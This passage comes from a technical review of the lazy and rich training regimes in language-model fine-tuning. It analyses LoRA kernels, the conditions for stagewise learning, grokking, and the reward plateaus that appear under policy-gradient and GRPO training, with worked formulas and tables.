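The natural-task assumption is less realistic, because it suits questions with one right answer better than open-ended text. Suppose "Sure" and "Certainly" are equally good ways to begin a reply. A perfect model gives each a probability of one half, so g is −0.5 whichever word the training example contains. Making the model wider does not change this. These errors cancel on average over many examples, but the theorem requires g to vanish on every one. Long written answers contain many such choices, so SFT on them falls outside the theorem even if the pretrained model is excellent.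 Training may still be lazy rather than rich if the learning rate is low or the run is short.

None of these theories covers RLVR either. They all analyse training on a fixed set of examples with given targets, whereas in RLVR the model trains on its own answers, which change as the model changes. Some reinforcement learning methods penalize departures from the starting model, much as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do. But the usual penalty is on changes in the output probabilities, and the bound Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove requires a penalty on changes in the weights.

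Training length also limits how well these theories apply. Malladi and colleagues hold the number of steps fixed while the width grows, so small departures from the linearized model cannot build up over a long run. The bound on the gap when training with a penalty grows with time. Both results therefore fit a short fine-tuning run on a few hundred examples better than they fit large-scale post-training. The optimizer is a further mismatch, since the sign-based kernel is reliable only for early Adam training and the other four theories use some form of plain gradient descent.

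Several of the remaining assumptions appear unchecked for large language models. A numerical guarantee from the penalty theorems would require values for L and L′ around the pretrained weights. The early-stopping theory assumes that the limiting kernel can represent the target function, and it scales attention scores differently from the conventional method.

The rich side of the theory also has gaps. In a diagonal linear network, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the absolute and relative scales throughout pretraining, so the initial weights still affect fine-tuning. But language models are commonly pretrained with weight decay, which gradually erases an imbalance between layers. The ResNet result with Adam and weight decay suggests that some of the effect can survive, but that model was far smaller and its training run far shorter. Language-model developers also do not reset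 the output layer before post-training. A direct test would be to pretrain the same language model at several relative scales, fine-tune each copy on the same data and compare how far their kernels drift.

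## Theory of low-rank adapters

The small number of parameters that LoRA trains does not imply that it is lazy. Chizat and colleagues' criterion does not include the number of weights, and the model f = w² leaves the lazy regime with only one weight. Removing parameters can even make training less lazy, because the remaining ones may have to move further to produce the same change in output.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) has a source of non-linearity that full fine-tuning lacks. In both methods, the network's output is a non-linear function of the weight matrix W. But LoRA trains the factors A and B, and their product BA is non-linear in them. LoRA training can therefore leave the lazy regime because of non-linearity in the network, in the product BA, or in both.

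### An adapter with two weights

The effect of the product is easiest to see when the network adds no curvature of its own. Let the output equal a single weight change, f = w. If gradient descent trains w directly, the model is lazy however far w moves. Now write w = ab, as LoRA would, with b starting at 0 and a at a₀, and fit w to a target s with half the squared error as the loss. The output has slope b with respect to a and slope a with respect to b, so the tangent kernel is

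K = a² + b².

It starts at a₀². With very small steps, gradient descent changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays equal to a₀². Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², the kernel at any point in training is

K = √(a₀⁴ + 4w²).

By the time w reaches s, the kernel has grown by a factor of √(1 + 4κ²), where κ = s/a₀². Chizat and colleagues' formula gives the same κ for this model. If s is a tenth of a₀², the kernel grows by about 2 percent and training is lazy. If s is twice a₀², the kernel grows about fourfold.

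Post-hoc linearization leads to the same conclusion. The linearized model holds a at a₀, so at the trained weights it outputs a₀b instead of ab. The table shows how much of the change in output a₀b reproduces under gradient descent and under sign updates, which resemble early training with Adam.

| s / a₀² | Kernel growth, gradient descent | Change reproduced, gradient descent | Change reproduced, sign updates |
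|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 times | 99.5% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 91% | 73% |
| 2 | 4.12 times | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 20 times | 31% | 27% |

Under gradient descent, *a* hardly moves at first because its gradient is proportional to *b*, which starts at zero. The size of a sign update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so *a* moves as fast as *b* once *b* is nonzero. The same adapter with the same target is therefore less lazy under sign updates than under gradient descent, and the difference is largest for moderate targets.

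### Initialization, scaling factor and learning rate

In practice, LoRA multiplies BA by a constant scaling factor, here c, and developers sometimes give A and B different learning rates. Let ρ be the learning rate of a divided by that of b. The same derivation then gives

kernel growth = √(1 + 4ρ(s / (c·a₀²))²).

Doubling the scaling factor has the same effect on laziness as halving the target, and doubling a₀ the same effect as quartering the target. If ρ is zero, a stays frozen, so the model is exactly linear in b and training is lazy at any distance. The same weight change can therefore be lazy under one LoRA configuration and far from lazy under another.

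For an adapter of rank r, ab becomes a sum of r such products, and a₀² in the formula becomes the sum of r squared starting values. If the scaling factor stays the same, a lower rank makes the second sum smaller and training less lazy. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) mentions two common choices of scaling factor, 1/r and 1/√r. In this example, the rank cancels out of the formula with 1/r, while a higher rank makes training lazier with 1/√r.

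As long as the steps are small, the overall learning rate affects only how fast this model trains. With larger steps, gradient descent is unstable near a solution if the learning rate exceeds 2/K, so if the kernel grows fourfold, the highest stable rate falls to about a quarter of what the starting gradients suggest. With a low rate and a fixed number of steps, training may end before w has moved far, and the run then stays lazy because it is unfinished.

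Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Yang and Hu that the initialization, scaling factor and learning rate of each weight matrix together determine whether a wide network learns features. They also quote a lemma that multiplying a matrix's scaling factor by γ, dividing its initial values by γ and dividing its learning rate by γ² (or by γ for Adam) leaves the network's outputs unchanged at every step. The formula above agrees with this lemma for gradient descent, since applying the change to a alone replaces c with γc, a₀ with a₀/γ and ρ with ρ/γ², which leaves the kernel growth unchanged.

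### When LoRA inherits the full kernel

The argument of Malladi and colleagues concerns the case in which A hardly moves. Consider one layer with input x and output h = Wx + BAx, and let δᵢ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to h on example i. Full fine-tuning of this layer has the kernel

K(i, j) = (δᵢ · δⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ).

At the start of LoRA training, B is zero, so the gradient with respect to A is zero and only B contributes. The kernel is then

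K(i, j) = (δᵢ · δⱼ)(Axᵢ · Axⱼ).

The only difference is that the random matrix A has compressed the layer's inputs to r numbers each. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of this kind roughly preserves inner products if r is large enough and the entries of A have a suitable scale. LoRA therefore starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If training is lazy, B stays close enough to zero for A to remain in effect untrained, and the two methods also learn in nearly the same way. (The formal definition of LoRA in the paper starts B at random and A at zero, the reverse of the usual convention, but the proof follows the usual one.)

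"Large enough" is demanding. For N training examples, the bound on the probability that some kernel entry is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible entry is

4N² · exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4).

With 32 examples, this bound drops below one only at a rank of about 270 for ε = 0.5 and about 3,700 for ε = 0.1. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8, where the bound is above one and so provides no guarantee.

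In their experiments, the two kernels performed more similarly than the bound would suggest. With 64 examples per label, regression with the LoRA kernel scored within about three points of regression with the full kernel on all six tasks compared. On SST-2, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, both reached 89.2 percent. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the full kernel reached 67.3 percent and the LoRA kernel 66.0. But ordinary LoRA fine-tuning reached 73.8 percent on QNLI, so the close match between the kernels does not mean that either one describes fine-tuning.

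Malladi and colleagues consider the theorem meaningful only if full fine-tuning is already lazy, and they limit it to plain gradient descent with a suitable prompt. They show that LoRA is lazy as well by applying their theorem about natural tasks to the network with its adapters attached and letting the rank grow in proportion to the width. The laziness thus comes from the small initial error and the scaling of the weights, not from the low rank. If full fine-tuning learns features, the theorem still relates the initial kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning, but it cannot be used to predict where training ends up.

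### Linear in the update but not in the factors

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, train A as well as B. They assume the network's output is linear in the weight change ΔW, then set ΔW = BA, as in LoRA. This makes the output quadratic in A and B together, as in the two-weight example, so training could in principle get stuck at a *spurious local minimum*, a point that no small change improves although a better solution exists elsewhere.

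Their first result is that the linearized problem always has a low-rank solution, provided it has a solution at all. With N examples and K outputs per example, there is a best solution whose rank r satisfies

r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

The proof compares the number of constraints with the number of free parameters. The KN predictions impose KN constraints on the weight change, while a solution of rank r has r(r + 1)/2 free parameters in the proof's symmetric version of the problem. If there are more free parameters than constraints, the solution can move in some direction without changing any prediction, and moving far enough lowers its rank. Repeating this step lowers the rank until r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN.

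Their second result is that if the adapter's rank r satisfies the opposite condition, r(r + 1)/2 > KN, the loss plus a small random term has no spurious local minima. If gradient descent converges, it will then almost surely reach a best solution. For 32 examples and two labels, KN is 64 and a rank of 11 is enough. For 10,000 examples and two labels, the condition requires a rank of 200. It requires much higher ranks for next-token prediction, because K is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 possible tokens, a single training token already requires a rank of 316. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it does not conflict with Hu and colleagues' success with very low ranks, but it does not explain that success either.

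Jang and colleagues assume laziness rather than derive it. They cite the experiments of Malladi and colleagues as support, and at one point summarize them as showing that fine-tuning with a prompt stays in the kernel regime, although this held for only some of the tasks. Their main experiments train linearized versions of RoBERTa-base and of image and speech models. All ranks reached the same training loss, which is consistent with the absence of bad local minima, but because the models were linearized, the experiments cannot test whether ordinary LoRA is lazy. Lower ranks also converged more slowly, which Jang and colleagues tentatively attribute to plateaus or saddle points. The theorem covers almost every small random perturbation of the loss, but not the unperturbed loss that developers use.

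"Kernel regime" therefore has two meanings for an adapter. In the first, the output is linear in ΔW, so the network's gradients with respect to W stay fixed. In the second, the output is linear in A and B, which also requires A to stay near its random start. The two-weight example meets the first definition exactly, because f = w, but with s at twice a₀² it fails the second, and its tangent kernel grows fourfold. The same LoRA run could thus count as lazy when linearized around W but not when linearized around A and B.

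Jang and colleagues note that ordinary weight decay on A and B amounts to a penalty on the nuclear norm of ΔW, the sum of its singular values. In the two-weight case, where w = ab, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 for a given product s is |s|, whereas weight decay on w itself would give a penalty of s²/2. A penalty proportional to size favours a few large directions, as does the rich regime in Anguita and colleagues' solvable network. An adapter can therefore have this preference even when the network around it is linear.

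Zheng and Proutiere make the stronger of the two assumptions to design a new initialization for adapters. They choose the starting values of A and B so that the predictions after LoRA training should match those after full fine-tuning. To make this tractable, they linearize the network under both methods and drop the product of the changes in A and B. In the two-weight example with standard initialization, the dropped term is 0.5 percent of the final update when s is a tenth of a₀² and 38 percent when s is twice a₀². To justify linearizing a pretrained model, they cite earlier experiments, including those of Malladi and colleagues. They also measure how far LoRA's outputs are from those of full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, which does not test how closely either method follows its linearization. Better accuracy would not confirm the approximation either, because an inaccurate linear model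 can still suggest a good starting point.

### A rank-1 update as large as the weights

Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, prove that low-rank training can work well outside the lazy regime. Their pretrained model is a two-layer network with k hidden units,

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ σ(wᵢ · x),

where σ is the activation function, each weight vector wᵢ has length one and the inputs x are random Gaussian vectors in d dimensions. A second network, the *teacher*, supplies the correct answers. It is identical except that each wᵢ becomes wᵢ + ξcᵢu. The vector u is a single direction in input space, the numbers cᵢ determine how strongly and with what sign each unit shifts along it, and ξ sets the overall size. All the shifts share one direction, so the teacher differs from the pretrained model by a matrix of rank 1. A *student* with the pretrained weights must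 find the update from examples that the teacher has labelled.

The student is given ξ but not u or c. Dayi and Chen give it random values ĉ in place of c, freeze them, and train only û, its estimate of the direction u. They use a fresh example at every step and rescale û to length one. The update is then linear in û, apart from the rescaling. Unlike in the setting of Jang and colleagues, the non-linearity comes mainly from the network, not from the product of two trained factors.

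When the pretrained weight vectors are at right angles, Dayi and Chen let ξ be a small constant times √k. This makes the update comparable in size to the pretrained weight matrix, whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is √k. They prove that û reaches a squared alignment of at least 1 − ε with u after a number of steps that grows as dk⁴/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. When the weight vectors are only required not to be too similar, they prove a comparable result with ξ = 1, where the number of steps grows as dk³/ε⁴. The guarantee holds with high probability over the data and the random signs, but only for some starting directions. From about half of them, û moves the wrong way, which can be fixed by restarting from the opposite direction.

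### Neither a kernel nor learning from scratch

Linearization fails at this size because the update changes which hidden units are active. With ReLU activation, a unit outputs zero when its input wᵢ · x is negative and passes the input through when it is positive. The linearized model lets these inputs change but keeps every unit on or off as it was in the pretrained network. If ξ = √k, each weight vector moves by its own length at a right angle, and the unit's input changes sign on a quarter of all examples. With ξ = 1 and 50 hidden units, the figure is about 4.5 percent. This is much closer to the lazy regime, but Dayi and Chen point out that a linearized model would still stop improving at some fixed error. They suggest that their result for ξ = 1 describes the later part of a long fine-tuning run, which refines what the linearized dynamics have already found.

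Learning from scratch is different in another way. If the pretrained weights are zero, the problem reduces to finding the direction of a single unit, which theorists have studied in detail. Let m be the alignment between û and u. On average, each step changes it by

mₜ₊₁ ≈ mₜ + η h(mₜ)(1 − mₜ²),

where η is the learning rate and h measures how strongly the gradient points towards u. A random direction in 1,000 dimensions starts with an alignment of about 0.03. From scratch, the value of h at that point depends on the activation function. For a cubic one known as the third Hermite polynomial, h is proportional to m², so the initial signal is about a thousandth of its eventual strength and training begins with a long plateau. The number of steps grows roughly as d², compared with d for the fine-tuning problem.

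In fine-tuning, h is already nonzero when m is zero. The slope of σ at the pretrained input wᵢ · x gives the teacher's outputs a component proportional to u · x, whatever the activation function looks like on average. This component produces a usable gradient from the first step. The gradient points towards u or away from it, depending on how the random ĉ matches c. Dayi and Chen prove that, when it points towards u, the signal never falls below half its initial strength. Pretrained features therefore remove the plateau without making the training lazy.

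They also prove that this advantage can be large. For every degree p above two, they construct a pretrained network and a rank-1 update that fine-tuning can learn in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Any method that learns the same teacher from scratch using only noisy averages of the label times a function of the input needs on the order of d^(p/2) such averages, or extremely precise ones. This class includes a common model of noisy gradient descent, but methods that reuse data or transform the labels fall outside it and can sometimes do better.

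### Simulations with larger and smaller updates

Dayi and Chen varied ξ in simulations with the cubic activation, 1,000 input dimensions and 20 hidden units, this time training û and ĉ together. For ξ up to about √k, training found the direction quickly. As they increased ξ further, the initial plateau returned and grew longer, and full recovery took longer. They expect this transition to occur when ξ is on the order of d^(1/4)·√k, but they have not proved it. If the unknown constant is one, that is about 25 in this setting, more than five times the norm of the pretrained weights.

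| Size of the update | Behaviour of training |
|---|---|
| ξ close to zero | Lazy, since the linearized model is accurate |
| ξ comparable to √k | Not lazy, but with a usable gradient from the start |
| ξ much larger than √k | A long initial plateau, as in learning from scratch |

In a separate simulation with ReLU units, 2,000 dimensions and ξ of the order of √k, ordinary low-rank training could reach a low loss, but linearized training could not. When û and ĉ trained together, the loss stayed high at first while û turned towards u, and ĉ hardly improved until û was fairly close to u. Training can therefore proceed in stages even when it starts from useful features. This is of interest because researchers have reported a sudden turn in the direction of a rank-1 adapter on a language model.

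This model simplifies a real adapter in several ways. The student's update has its full size ξ from the first step and only has to rotate, whereas LoRA starts from a zero update that must also grow. The proof requires u to be at right angles to all the pretrained weight vectors, and Dayi and Chen give an example in which several different updates are equally good when this condition fails. In simulations with ReLU units, however, overlap between u and the pretrained weights had little effect on the course of training. Dayi and Chen also found that training ĉ along with û was about twice as fast as training û with ĉ frozen, so freezing ĉ does not seem to be why training succeeds. The extension to many layers and higher ranks remains open. For a language model, the simulations suggest measuring how far BA moves the inputs to the activation functions, since the number of trainable parameters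 does not depend on ξ.

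## What each regime predicts about stages

Under some conditions, lazy fine-tuning should have few stages when training is supervised. But few stages do not imply that training is lazy, because a network that learns features from a pretrained start can also improve smoothly. Under reinforcement learning, a network can stall for a long time and then improve rapidly even though its kernel never changes. Both behaviors occur in models small enough to solve by hand.

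### A fixed kernel gives an order of learning

Jacot and colleagues showed that, with a fixed kernel and a squared-error loss, the error splits into components that shrink independently, each in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the component's eigenvalue and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. All components start shrinking at once, and each shrinks fastest at the start, when it is largest, so there is no plateau.

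The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss in SFT. A fixed kernel makes the outputs linear in the weights, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so the loss is convex in the weights. On a convex surface, small gradient steps never make the gradient longer. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so it falls more and more slowly. In lazy supervised training, the training loss therefore cannot stall and later speed up unless something else changes, such as the learning rate. (Many SFT runs do raise the learning rate over the first steps, so the fair comparison is against the accumulated learning rate.)

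Lazy training can still learn some things long before others. If the kernel has eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the three corresponding components of the error halve at about t = 0.7, 69 and 6,900. Plots of training often use a logarithmic time axis, on which this loss curve looks like a staircase.

But these steps are much weaker than a stagewise transition. A component takes 0.1/λ to get its first 10 percent learned and another 2.2/λ, about 21 times as long, to go from 10 to 90 percent. Its learning never suddenly speeds up. If checkpoints are equally spaced, even the slowest component moves fastest in the first interval, although it might move too little to notice.

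### Plateaus from a small start

Adding a second factor changes this. As in the two-weight adapter, let the output be w = ab and the target s, but now start the factors at the same small value. Gradient descent keeps them equal, so the kernel a² + b² is 2w, and the output follows

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

The factor w on the right-hand side creates a plateau. While w is small, the gradients are small too, so learning speeds up only as w grows. From w = 0.001 with s = 1, training starts at 0.4 percent of its top speed. It reaches half the target at t = 3.45, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 2.2 time units. Starting from w = 0.000001 doubles the time to the halfway point but leaves the length of the rise unchanged, so a smaller starting value makes the rise look more abrupt.

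Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for a linear network with one hidden layer. They decomposed the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with a strength s, and showed that from suitable starting weights each mode follows an S-shaped curve. Stronger modes rise earlier. From a start of 0.001, a mode of strength 1 is 90 percent learned at t = 4.6, while a mode of strength 0.25 is only 10 percent learned at t = 6.6. Between those times the loss hardly falls. In their simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a non-linear network on the same task, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

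The sharpest version of this behaviour appears in diagonal linear networks, the type that Anguita and colleagues used for their theory of fine-tuning. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) let the starting weights shrink towards zero and speed up time to compensate. They proved that training then becomes a series of jumps between saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although better solutions exist nearby. At each saddle, the network has the best solution available with only some of its coordinates switched on. In their two-dimensional example, the coefficients jump from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2), so the first coordinate switches on, switches off and returns with the opposite sign. These jumps are stagewise transitions, and the theory predicts when they happen, but they depend on a start close to zero.

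### Smooth feature learning from a pretrained start

A pretrained network does not start close to zero on features it already uses. If the two-factor model starts at w = 0.3 instead of 0.001, it reaches half the target at t = 0.42. It starts at 84 percent of its top speed, and its squared error is already falling at within 1 percent of its fastest rate. The curve is smooth, with no visible plateau, but that does not prove that training is lazy. Here it is not, because the kernel still more than triples, from 0.6 to 2.

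With the usual LoRA start, where b is zero and a is not, an adapter's kernel can change even more without affecting the shape of the learning curve. The adapter's output changes at the rate √(a₀⁴ + 4w²)(s − w), which falls throughout training if s is less than √2 a₀². At that limit the kernel triples, so even a threefold change may not be visible in the curve's shape. When s is 2a₀², the kernel grows fourfold, but training still starts at 88 percent of its top speed.

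Pretraining does not remove every plateau, however. The equations of Anguita and colleagues show both smooth and stagewise learning in a single run. In one example, the two layers start balanced at a scale of 0.001, the second layer is reset to zero before fine-tuning, every coefficient has a fine-tuning target of 1, and the inputs let the coefficients evolve independently. A coefficient that was already 1 after pretraining reaches half its target at t = 0.33, slowing down throughout. A coefficient that pretraining left at zero reaches half its target at t = 3.45, after spending most of that time near zero. On this account, fine-tuning should be smooth where it reuses old features and could still be stagewise where it needs new ones.

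### Grokking as a move from lazy to rich training

Training can also start in the lazy regime and later move into feature learning. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as an explanation of grokking. In this account, the network first fits the training examples with its starting features, which generalize poorly, and learns better features only later.

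Their main experiment trains a two-layer network on a regression problem whose target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. Each hidden unit applies the function h + (ε/2)h², so a small ε gives a starting kernel that strongly favours linear functions, although the target is quadratic. With D input dimensions, a fixed kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, whereas a network that turns its hidden weights towards the right direction needs only on the order of D. When the number of examples is between these two amounts, only feature learning can succeed.

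When Kumar and colleagues trained the network by plain gradient descent without weight decay, the training loss fell early while the test loss rose. They split the test loss into three parts, which measure the size of the hidden weights, their misalignment with the target direction, and the strength of the linear functions that the network has wrongly learned. The early rise came from the linear part. The test loss fell once the hidden weights began to align with the target, at around 1,000 to 2,000 passes over the data.

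The case for their explanation rests on what happened when they varied the conditions.

- **Output scale:** They multiplied the network's output by a constant α, subtracted the initial output and divided the learning rate by α², so that early training proceeded at the same speed for every α. A larger α makes training lazier. It lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. At very large α, the network never learned the features and performed poorly.
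- **Fit between kernel and task:** A larger ε, which suits the starting kernel better to the target, made the test loss fall almost at once. A smaller ε lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because it forced the network to learn features.
- **Amount of data:** In one comparison, the network failed to generalize from 50 examples, grokked with 120 and generalized without delay from 500.
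- **Starting weights:** Mixing a small part of the final solution into the random initial weights removed the early rise in test loss.

The last result comes closest to fine-tuning, since pretraining also places part of a solution in the starting weights.

Changing α also controlled grokking on handwritten digits and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. In the transformer, stronger weight decay removed the delay and a larger α brought it back. Earlier explanations had attributed grokking to weight decay and a shrinking weight norm, but Kumar and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay in networks whose weight norm grew.

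The evidence is weaker for the transformer than for the regression problem. The transformer grokked even though its loss soon diverged from that of its linearized model. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a move from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

Under their conditions, grokking is unlikely when fine-tuning on a familiar task, because the pretrained kernel already suits it. Grokking is more likely on a task unlike anything in pretraining, with a moderate amount of data. Training would also have to continue well after the training loss is low, but ordinary fine-tuning often stops after a few passes. A run that meets these conditions and is still lazy at step 1,000 could therefore leave the lazy regime by step 100,000.

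### Other causes of late generalization

Grokking by itself does not show that the regime has changed, because it also occurs in models with no features to learn. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found it in logistic regression, where the kernel is fixed by construction. When a straight boundary can almost separate the training examples, the loss has nearly flat directions, and training can stay near a poor solution arbitrarily long. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and Gaussian processes.

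These results do not contradict the argument about convex losses, which covers only the training loss. The loss on new examples weights the components of the error differently and can improve late in training. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods* (2021) compares a model trained on finite data with one trained on the true distribution and identifies three stages in kernel regression, even though the dynamics are linear throughout.

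Some useful features may also be slow to learn. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a classifier with one informative input of small size ε and many inputs of pure noise. The noise inputs have ordinary weights, while the informative input's coefficient is a product of two weights. The noise weights quickly fit the training labels. If the two factors start equal, the informative coefficient then follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the two-factor model, over a time proportional to 1/ε. The delay does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay can prevent the model from ever reaching high test accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may likewise be a separation between fast and slow learning.

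In their model, kernel drift can also miss feature learning. In one of their settings, ε is 0.01 and there are 360 noise inputs. Fully learning the informative coefficient changes each kernel entry by about 0.02, while the noise alone gives entries with a typical size of 19 between different examples and 360 for an example with itself, so an average over all entries would show almost no drift. Post-hoc linearization detects the change. If the informative coefficient grows from 0.001 to 1, the linearized model reproduces only about 6 percent of that change.

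*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay to states in which training gets stuck until random noise in the gradients frees it, with no lazy phase involved. The expected wait grows exponentially with batch size divided by learning rate, and a task can produce up to one stage per learnable feature. Varying the batch size would help distinguish this explanation from that of Kumar and colleagues, whose main experiments used plain gradient descent.

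### A sudden rise in reward with a fixed kernel

The argument against stages in lazy training depended on a convex loss. Expected reward has no such property, and this matters for RLVR.

Consider one question with a right and a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds, also called the logit. Suppose z is linear in the weights, so that the kernel is a constant k and training is exactly lazy. Cross-entropy on the correct answer moves the logit at the rate

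dz/dt = k(1 − p).

A plain policy gradient, which raises the expected reward by making rewarded answers more likely, moves it on average at the rate

dz/dt = k p(1 − p).

The policy gradient has the extra factor p because the model learns only from the correct answers it produces, which make up one in a thousand of its samples at p = 0.001. Solving the two equations gives the elapsed time as the change in (z + eᶻ)/k for cross-entropy and in (2z + eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/k for the policy gradient.

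A model that cannot learn features can still show a long plateau followed by a sudden rise. Starting from a success rate of p = 0.001, cross-entropy training takes 7.9/k to reach 0.5 and another 10.2/k to reach 0.9. The policy gradient takes 1,013/k to reach 0.5 and then only 13/k to reach 0.9. Under the policy gradient, the success rate stays below 10 percent for almost all of the training time, then climbs from 10 to 90 percent in 27/k.

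In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues trained a model on several tasks at once, with logits linear in the weights and all weights shared across tasks. Under supervised training, the log-likelihood rose smoothly. Under the policy gradient, progress on one task tended to hold back the others, which then had to start from a low success rate. With eight tasks, the runs passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. Because logits linear in the weights have a fixed kernel, this shows that training can go through a series of stages without learning new features. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation with a separate logit for each action, in which a policy gradient with a bad start stayed near an inferior action for about eight million iterations.

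### Reward normalization in GRPO

Most RLVR runs do not use the plain policy gradient. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When correct answers are rare, the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the update.

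Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this normalization optimizes. With very large groups, GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. For a single logit, this gives

dz/dt = k √(p(1 − p)).

The time to reach p = 0.5 falls from 1,013/k to 63/k. But this assumes a group large enough to estimate the success rate, which takes thousands of answers at p = 0.001. With M answers per group, Davis and Recht's formula implies that GRPO enlarges the average update at very low p by a factor of only √(M − 1). For 16 answers, that factor is about 3.9, which shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its original length.

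| Objective, with a fixed kernel | From 0.1% to 10% | From 0.1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.8/k | 7.9/k | 10.2/k |
| Plain policy gradient | 1,000/k | 1,013/k | 13/k |
| GRPO, very large groups | 58/k | 63/k | 5.3/k |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 263/k | 268/k | 5.7/k |

These are averages. At p = 0.001, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 contain a correct answer, and a group without one produces no update, so real progress on such a question would come in rare small jumps. Using Adam would also change the times.

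Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, observed a plateau of this shape in a language model. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles in an invented language, none of which it had solved in 128 attempts. The model made no progress under GRPO when only complete solutions were rewarded. They then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed, which made it possible for the model to find some complete solutions, and switched back to the stricter reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, then rapidly reached nearly 100 percent.

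Sun and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a new strategy. They may be right, but the curve alone cannot establish it, since a fixed kernel would also produce a plateau from such a low start. The relative lengths of the two phases are better evidence. For groups of 16 and a starting success rate of 0.5 percent, the one-logit model predicts that reaching 10 percent should take nearly five times as long as rising from 10 to 90 percent. A much sharper rise than this would suggest that the kernel had grown, or that progress on some puzzles had helped with others.

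Feature learning does not guarantee a plateau in RLVR either. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a small transformer that learns through its attention layer, so its internal representations change. It trains on problems that take different numbers of steps to solve. If each level of difficulty requires only a few more steps than the last, progress on one level makes the next learnable and the reward rises steadily. If the gaps are large, the same network goes through long plateaus and sudden jumps. Supervised training on the intermediate steps gets it past the flat region that stops reinforcement learning on long problems.

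The mix of questions also affects what an average score can show. Under the plain policy gradient with a fixed kernel, questions with starting success rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent reach 50 percent at times of about 13/k, 108/k and 1,013/k. A benchmark with many questions spread over this range would improve gradually even if every hard question improved suddenly. Low starting success rates should likewise delay progress on hard problems under either regime, although Nguyen and colleagues associate such late progress with lazy training in RLVR.

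### Scores with a cut-off

A jump can also come from the way researchers score the model. Suppose the logit for a correct answer rises by 0.01 per step, from −5 to 5. If the score checks only whether the model's most likely answer is correct, it stays at zero for 500 steps and then jumps to one, even though the logit keeps rising at the same rate.

Long answers produce a milder version of the same effect, because an all-or-nothing score shows little of the early improvement in per-token accuracy. If an answer needs 20 correct tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability 0.8, the whole answer is right about 1 percent of the time. That rises to about 12 percent at 0.9 and 82 percent at 0.99.

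Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a case in which the accuracy threshold alone creates the appearance of grokking. A linear model learns to copy another linear model by gradient descent on squared error, and a prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a small threshold. With 0.9 input dimensions per training example, the test loss late in training is about 380 times the training loss, but both fall at the same exponential rate, so the training loss crosses the threshold first. At a learning rate of 0.01, their formula for strict thresholds gives a delay of about 56,000 steps before test accuracy catches up. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump in accuracy is an artefact of the measure and does not reflect a change from memorization to understanding.

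Kumar and colleagues found the same problem when they trained one network to imitate another. The run seemed to grok under some thresholds and not under others, while the training and test losses fell together throughout. The problem also arises in fine-tuning whenever a study counts answers that pass a threshold. Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly, often do this. Recording the log-probabilities of fixed answers at each checkpoint is a better way to look for a transition.

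### Observations that would separate the regimes

Most learning curves are compatible with both regimes, so a useful test has to compare the curve with what the starting gradients predict. One test applies post-hoc linearization to checkpoints before and after a rise. Another checks whether the logits speed up by more than the training signal does. In the one-logit policy-gradient model, the logit's speed divided by p(1 − p) always equals k if the kernel is fixed, so an increase in this ratio during the rise would show that the kernel had changed. With many examples, the same check needs the full kernel matrix.

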